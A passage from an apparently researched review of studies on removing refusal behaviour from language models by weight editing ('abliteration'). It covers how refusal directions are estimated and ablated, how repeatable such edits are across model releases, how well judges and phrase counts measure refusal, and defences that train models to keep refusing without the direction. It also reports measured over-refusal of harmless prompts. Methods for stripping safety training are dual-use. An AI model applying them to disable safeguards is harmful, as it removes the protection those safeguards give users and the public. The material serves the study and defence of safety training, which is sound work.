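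Petrov's explanation is that subtracting a matched set cancels the topic and leaves a difference about a tenth as long, which is too short to have an effect when removed. But standard directional ablation first scales the direction to length 1, so (3,4) and (0.3,0.4) would give the same edit. A short difference is still a problem because errors in the averages change its direction more. For example, an error of (0.4,−0.3) turns (3,4) into (3.4,3.7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the true direction. The same error turns (0.3,0.4) into (0.7,0.1), which has a similarity of only 0.71.

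Matching alone may not explain the failure. On a separate geometric test, one version of the matched directions captured 60% of the difference between refused and answered prompts, not far below the 69% for the unmatched ones. Petrov also removed several directions at once with equal weight, which could have diluted a useful one, and tested only one small model with an unusual architecture. Son and colleagues matched the topics of their prompts and found directions that generally increased refusal when added, so matched prompts can yield a working direction, at least for inducing refusal.

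### Why steering varies from prompt to prompt

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and the opposite effect on many individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how steering changed a model's preference between two answers. For each behavior, the researchers built vectors from 250 training examples, using several types of prompt, and tested them on 500 other examples. Vectors from every type of prompt shifted the average preference in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual examples moved the other way. For the six behaviors that were hardest to steer, about half did.

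A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), tested whether the training examples could predict this. Each example gives its own difference dᵢ between the activations for the two answers, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Their agreement is

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, s).

Suppose two examples have differences (3,1) and (3,−1). Their average is (3,0), and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1,3) and (1,−3), the average is (1,0) and the agreement is only 0.32. In the second case, the average leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in either example.

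Across 36 datasets, those with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Researchers could therefore compute agreement before an intervention to judge whether a single vector is likely to work. However, these experiments measured preferences between two answers, so they don't show how often steering against refusal would make refusal more likely. Agreement also describes a whole dataset, so researchers can't use it to identify which prompts will show the reverse effect.

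## The same intervention across model families and releases

The effect of an edit also depends on the model. In 2026, the developer of one editing method reported that removing a refusal direction, which had worked easily on older models, often failed on the latest ones. If that were true in general, safety training might have become harder to undo. Richard Young tested the claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* by editing older and newer releases in the same way. "Abliteration" is an informal name for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing.

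### Five pairs of releases

The models in four of the pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families. The fifth pair was two smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Young used three direction-based methods on every model, a fourth on the small pair, and one optimization-based method. The optimization-based method adjusts the weights, without estimating a direction, until the network's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones. For each model and method, Young tried 100 versions of the edit and discarded those with a KL divergence above 0.1 on the first token of replies to harmless prompts, the same limit that Arditi and colleagues used. From the rest, Young kept the version whose replies contained the fewest refusal phrases. Young then used WildGuard, which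 was not used in the search, to label the selected models' replies to 972 held-out harmful prompts.

The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based figures are averages across methods.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based editing | After optimization-based editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
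| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusal was harder to remove from some newer releases than from the older ones, and easier to remove from others. The refusal that remained in newer releases ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than in older ones after direction-based editing, and from 26 points lower to 34 points higher after optimization-based editing.

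Before any edit (first column), the newer Qwen model refused 13.1 points more than its predecessor, so the 10.7-point gap after direction-based editing doesn't mean that it resisted the editing better. The newer Mistral Small model started 17.9 points higher than its predecessor and ended slightly lower, so the edits removed more refusal from it. OLMo is the only pair in which the newer model refused much more after direction-based editing and the starting rates can't explain the difference.

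These figures also depend on how thorough the search was. Some edited versions that other people had already published refused far fewer of the same prompts than Young's did. So the refusal rate after a limited search is an upper limit on the rate that would remain after a better search.

### How much of the difference is chance

Each search starts from random choices, so repeating it can lead to a different edit. Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a new random seed. The refusal rate changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. After optimization-based editing, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed, but there was no difference with the second.

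If dᵢ is the change between the two runs in case i, the standard deviation of a single run is

σ = √(Σdᵢ² / 2n).

Across 10 cases, the standard deviation between runs is about 9.2 points. Comparing two releases takes two runs, which raises the standard deviation of the difference by a factor of √2, to about 13 points. A difference must therefore exceed about 26 points to be clearly distinguishable from run-to-run variation. For example, one direction-based method left 16.4 points more refusal in the newer Gemma model. A second run could easily produce a difference of that size, even though the margin of error from the choice of prompts is only about 3 points. Of 16 such comparisons in the larger pairs, only five exceeded the threshold.

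Even the count of five assumes that the estimate of 9.2 points applies to every model. That estimate comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models may vary more or less. The variation may also depend on the refusal rate, since a model that refuses almost nothing has little room to vary. Young therefore tried a second version, in which the standard deviation is 0.83 × p(1 − p) for a refusal rate p. That gives about 21 points at a rate of 50% and 4 points at 5%. Under this version, just one of the 16 comparisons stood out. Both versions fitted the ten repeated searches about equally well.

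When Young averaged the direction-based methods within each pair, the OLMo increase was the only difference between releases that stood out under both versions. With the optimization-based method, the differences for Qwen (+34.4) and Gemma (−26.0) were larger than most, but they came from one run per model and stood out only if the variation was the same at every refusal rate.

### How the Gemma result reversed

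Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from four public benchmarks. The other 200 asked for malicious code and came from a collection that Young had compiled. After direction-based editing, the newer Gemma model refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than the older one but 6.8 points fewer of the public prompts. The overall figure mixes the two:

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ +4.7.

Code requests made up 21% of the prompts. If they had made up less than about 12%, the overall result would have been negative, and the newer model would have appeared easier to edit. Part of the difference between code requests and public prompts existed before the edit. The unedited newer model refused 27.0 points more of the code requests and 5.7 points fewer of the public prompts than the older one. The OLMo result was also uneven, but it increased on both sets, by 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8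 points on the code requests.

### Phrase counts, judges and human labels

The search counted refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens of each reply. Averaged over 42 edited models, this count was within half a point of WildGuard's refusal rate on the held-out prompts, but in a typical model the two differed by about 7 points. Overcounts in some models offset undercounts in others, so the close average doesn't show that the count is accurate for any one model.

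Phrase matching agreed less closely with WildGuard when it covered the full reply. It found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because models often put a warning or disclaimer late in a long answer. Editing also weakened their agreement on individual replies, with Cohen's κ falling from 0.73 for the original models to 0.39 for the edited ones. WildGuard and a second judge model still agreed well (κ = 0.82).

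These disagreements could have changed the main conclusion. After optimization-based editing, phrase counts on the 100 prompts used in the search were on average about 20 points higher for the newer models, but WildGuard's results on the held-out prompts differed little on average.

Young did not collect human labels, so the experiment can't show whether the phrase list or the judge was right. Other researchers have compared such methods with human labels. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labeled 200 responses from 32 models. Phrase matching was usually right when it flagged a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared WildGuard with the majority view of three people on 50 responses. The table gives the agreement with human labels as Cohen's κ.

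| Human-labeled responses | Phrase matching | WildGuard | Judge trained to detect refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, cited in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* | 0.37 | 0.61 | about 0.81 |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | not tested | 0.80 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | 0.93 | not tested |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | not tested | 0.92 | not tested |

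Phrase matching did worst wherever researchers compared it with a judge. But the same method can score very differently on different responses. WildGuard's scores, for example, range from 0.61 to 0.93. The highest scores come from fairly easy material. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* left out empty and degenerate replies, which are the ones that cause trouble after an edit. Young points out that no one had yet checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models.

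Another reason to doubt WildGuard on the OLMo pair was that the same developer made WildGuard and OLMo and trained both on some of the same prompts. With the second judge, the direction-based increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the result.

Of the replies from the larger edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier judged only about 75% harmful.

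### What first-token KL divergence misses

The limit on KL divergence was meant to keep the edits from damaging the models. Young checked this with five tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and programming. Across 56 edited models, the change in average score had practically no correlation with first-token KL divergence (−0.03). The two largest losses, of 21.4 and 8.1 points, came from edits that stayed within the limit.

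A first-token measure can't detect changes that come later in a reply. Suppose the right reply has four tokens, "The answer is 12", and the original model gives each a probability of 0.9. An edited model has the same probabilities for the first three tokens but gives "12" only 0.3. Its first-token KL divergence is zero, yet it will usually get the answer wrong. The measure can also exaggerate a trivial change. If the original model starts with "The" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and an edit swaps those figures, the divergence is about 1.76, far above the limit of 0.1, even if the rest of the reply is just as good.

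Young also used a measure that covers the whole reply. It takes the original model's answer y, which has T tokens, and averages how much less probable the edited model finds each one:

D = (1/T) Σ [log p_original(yₜ) − log p_edited(yₜ)].

In the first example, only the last token contributes, and D is log(0.9/0.3)/4 ≈ 0.27. Models with a larger D tended to lose more capability (correlation −0.48), so D was a better warning sign, though far from precise. It still compares the models only on the original model's answer, whereas in a real conversation an edited model that picks a wrong token has to continue from its own mistake.

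An earlier study by the same author, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), shows how much capability losses can vary between models. It compared three implementations of direction-based editing on three models. The table gives the change in GSM8K score in percentage points.

| Model | Original score | Implementation A | Implementation B | Implementation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
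| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so most of these changes could be noise, but the loss of 18.81 points is too large to be noise. Implementation A's average loss of 7.81 points therefore comes mostly from one model. Scores on MMLU and a commonsense reasoning test never changed by more than 1.6 points, even for that model.

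The other two edits of Yi left its arithmetic nearly intact, so the damage more likely came from that particular edit than from mechanisms shared by refusal and mathematical reasoning, a possibility Young suggests. It was also a single run, so a repeat might have turned out differently. First-token KL divergence would have been misleading here too, because with implementation A it was higher in Mistral (0.32), which lost almost nothing, than in Yi (0.25).

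### Why the same edit works on one model and not another

Differences in safety training may explain some of the variation between models. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 open models and found that the type of safety training was the best single predictor of how far refusals fell. The median drop was about 30 points in models trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Most Qwen3 models, trained with a form of reinforcement learning, lost only 5 to 8 points. But the type of training is correlated with the developer, the data and the model family, so it may not be the cause. Gemma models with the same type of training lost from 13 to 48 points.

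Their results for Mistral show that such a ranking can depend heavily on the test. They classed Mistral Small as fully resistant, with a drop of less than 1 point. In Young's experiment, Mistral Small 3.2 refused 73.6% of harmful prompts before editing and between 4.0% and 28.5% afterward, depending on the method. The prompts and releases may have differed, but a small drop in one experiment is weak evidence that a model resists editing in general.

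In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison of versions of one small model pretrained on different safety data. The version trained on several kinds of safety data kept most of its refusals after editing. Versions that had learned a narrow style of refusal were more vulnerable. This fits Labunets's finding that varied refusal openings make ablation less effective. Young mentions varied openings as a possible reason for the OLMo result but did not test this.

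A model's architecture can also make an edit incomplete. The Gemma and OLMo models in Young's experiment multiply each coordinate of an attention or MLP part's output by its own factor before adding the output to the residual stream. This rescaling can reintroduce a component along the refusal direction after the edit has removed it. For example, if the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), an edited part might output (4, −3), which has no component along that direction. If the model then doubles the second coordinate, the result is (4, −6), which has a component of −2.4.

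As a control, Young applied a version of one direction-based edit that accounts for this rescaling. Refusals fell further in all four models, by 3.1 to 19.9 points. The difference between the two OLMo releases under that method narrowed only from 61.4 to 57.0 points, so this feature of the architecture can't explain much of it. The control edits also caused the two large capability losses mentioned earlier. Model size may also matter, since editing many features at once badly damaged Gemma 2 2B but not the larger models in the same family.

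A third possibility is redundancy, meaning that other mechanisms can still produce a refusal when one fails. Self-repair by later layers would have a similar effect. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that any redundancy in ordinary models doesn't protect them. In four models, removing a single direction still sharply increased harmful compliance, even though other researchers have found several refusal directions in such models. Redundancy might still explain why the newer OLMo model resisted the direction-based methods but not the optimization-based one. Young cautions that the two kinds of method differ in several other ways, including how many changes they can make to the weights.

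Finally, the direction itself may be wrong. The newer Gemma model refused 89.3% of harmful prompts before editing and 90.1% after one direction-based method, but almost none after optimization-based editing. Someone who tried only the direction-based method would have wrongly concluded that the model was highly resistant.

Poor estimates can come from the contrast set, or from a few coordinates with extremely large values. Suppose the true difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (3,4,0), which has length 5. If the third coordinate varies by hundreds from prompt to prompt, the two averages could easily differ by 20 there by chance. The estimate would then be (3,4,20), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the true direction. Other researchers have blamed such coordinates for a similar failure in Gemma 3. However, both Gemma models that Young tested have unusually large scaling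 factors, and the method failed so completely in only one of them.

Chance in training can also affect which direction is usable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* studied twelve models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The layer and token position chosen by one selection rule passed the usual quality filters in only five of them. With a position suited to each model, ablation doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve. A fixed procedure can therefore seem to fail on a model that is no more robust than the others.

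### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Developers can also make refusal resistant on purpose. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, ablated the refusal direction during training and taught the model to refuse anyway. Their training loss has the form

L = p × L_refuse(direction ablated) + (1 − p) × L_refuse(direction intact) + L_answer.

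The first two terms are small when the model assigns a high probability to refusing a harmful prompt, and p is the share of the time that the direction is missing. The last term rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts. Without it, the model could succeed by refusing everything. Because the direction moves as the weights change, the researchers re-estimated it every few steps.

They had reason to expect this to help against jailbreaks too, because in three models, four kinds of jailbreak all moved activations roughly opposite to refusal, and putting the refusal component back made most of the jailbreaks fail. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer with the refusal direction ablated.

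| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same data without ablation. It helped much less in Llama and Mistral, so most of the improvement in those models comes from the ablation. In Gemma, it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. Training with ablation had small measured side effects. MMLU fell by at most 0.7 points, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by 4 points in Mistral and hardly changed in Llama and Gemma. Training with ablation needed about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on a text) than ordinary fine-tuning. An older defense that searches for jailbreaks during training needed more than 2,500 times as many.

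The over-refusal result may be too favorable, because the training data included 150 other prompts from XSTest. The trained models were also still vulnerable to some jailbreaks, especially ones that led them to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless prompts they used to estimate the direction were not varied enough.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a variant that ablates the direction at random layers and token positions. Ablating too rarely gave weak protection, and ablating too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In their tests, keeping the direction fixed worked better than recalculating it during training, as Yu and colleagues had done.

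Coalson and Hong tried to build in the redundancy that ordinary models lack. In each of ten rounds, they found a new refusal direction, ablated it together with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions afterwards raised harmful compliance only from 0% to 1%. In a control model trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round, harmful compliance reached 97%. So having several directions that can cause refusal is not enough to protect it unless the model also learns to refuse when the others are missing. The test ablated only the ten directions used in training, so a new search might find others that suppress refusal more effectively.

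Their method caused less over-refusal on average than four other defenses, but the increase varied by model. The share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell from 98% to 92% in Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B.

### Whether the protection holds

Coalson and Hong left Yu and colleagues' method out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) reimplemented it in Llama 3.2 1B. They also tested an alternative method that trains the model to have similar average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and uses distillation to penalize departures from the original model's output probabilities.

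They removed one direction, estimated another in the edited model, removed that too, and repeated this for up to 20 directions. The table gives the number of directions they had to remove before the refusal rate on harmful prompts was clearly below 30%.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Directions removed | Harmless prompts refused before ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 7.8% |
| Trained under ablation, one pass through the data | 9 | 23.8% |
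| Trained under ablation, three passes | 12 | 21.2% |
| Similar averages, with distillation | 11 | 3.6% |

Training under ablation gave partial protection but caused much more over-refusal than Yu and colleagues had reported. The protection persisted when Merchan and colleagues optimized a set of 16 directions against each model. The version trained for one pass still refused 75.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 26.8% for the original, though it also refused 26.4% of harmless ones.

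The three-pass version also scored lower than the original on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, but mostly because the format of its answers had changed. When the scoring program accepted only answers in the required format, the three-pass version scored 20.2% and the original 32.6%. When the program took the last number in the reply, the scores were 41.2% and 43.8%. In a shorter experiment, adding distillation to training under ablation cut refusals of harmless prompts from 27.2% to 1.6%, but MMLU ended 3.7 points below the original model's score.

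The rival is less robust than the table suggests, because the usual search for directions skips the network's last layers. In the table, it has almost as much protection as the original model and little over-refusal. When Merchan and colleagues searched every layer, removing three directions was enough to defeat the rival, while the original model stayed above the threshold even after 20 were removed. In a small Qwen model, removing one direction defeated the rival and removing two defeated the original. The rival's training seems to have moved the refusal signal to layers that the usual search skips. Young cites a similar result, in which adversarial training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions.

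Merchan and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Single runs are common in this kind of work. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defense, lists seven earlier ones. Their developers tested them on two to five base models each, and only one team repeated any test with different random seeds, for a single type of jailbreak. Most of the tests involved ablating a refusal direction. Young recommends also testing such defenses against optimization-based editing, because it doesn't need to find a direction.
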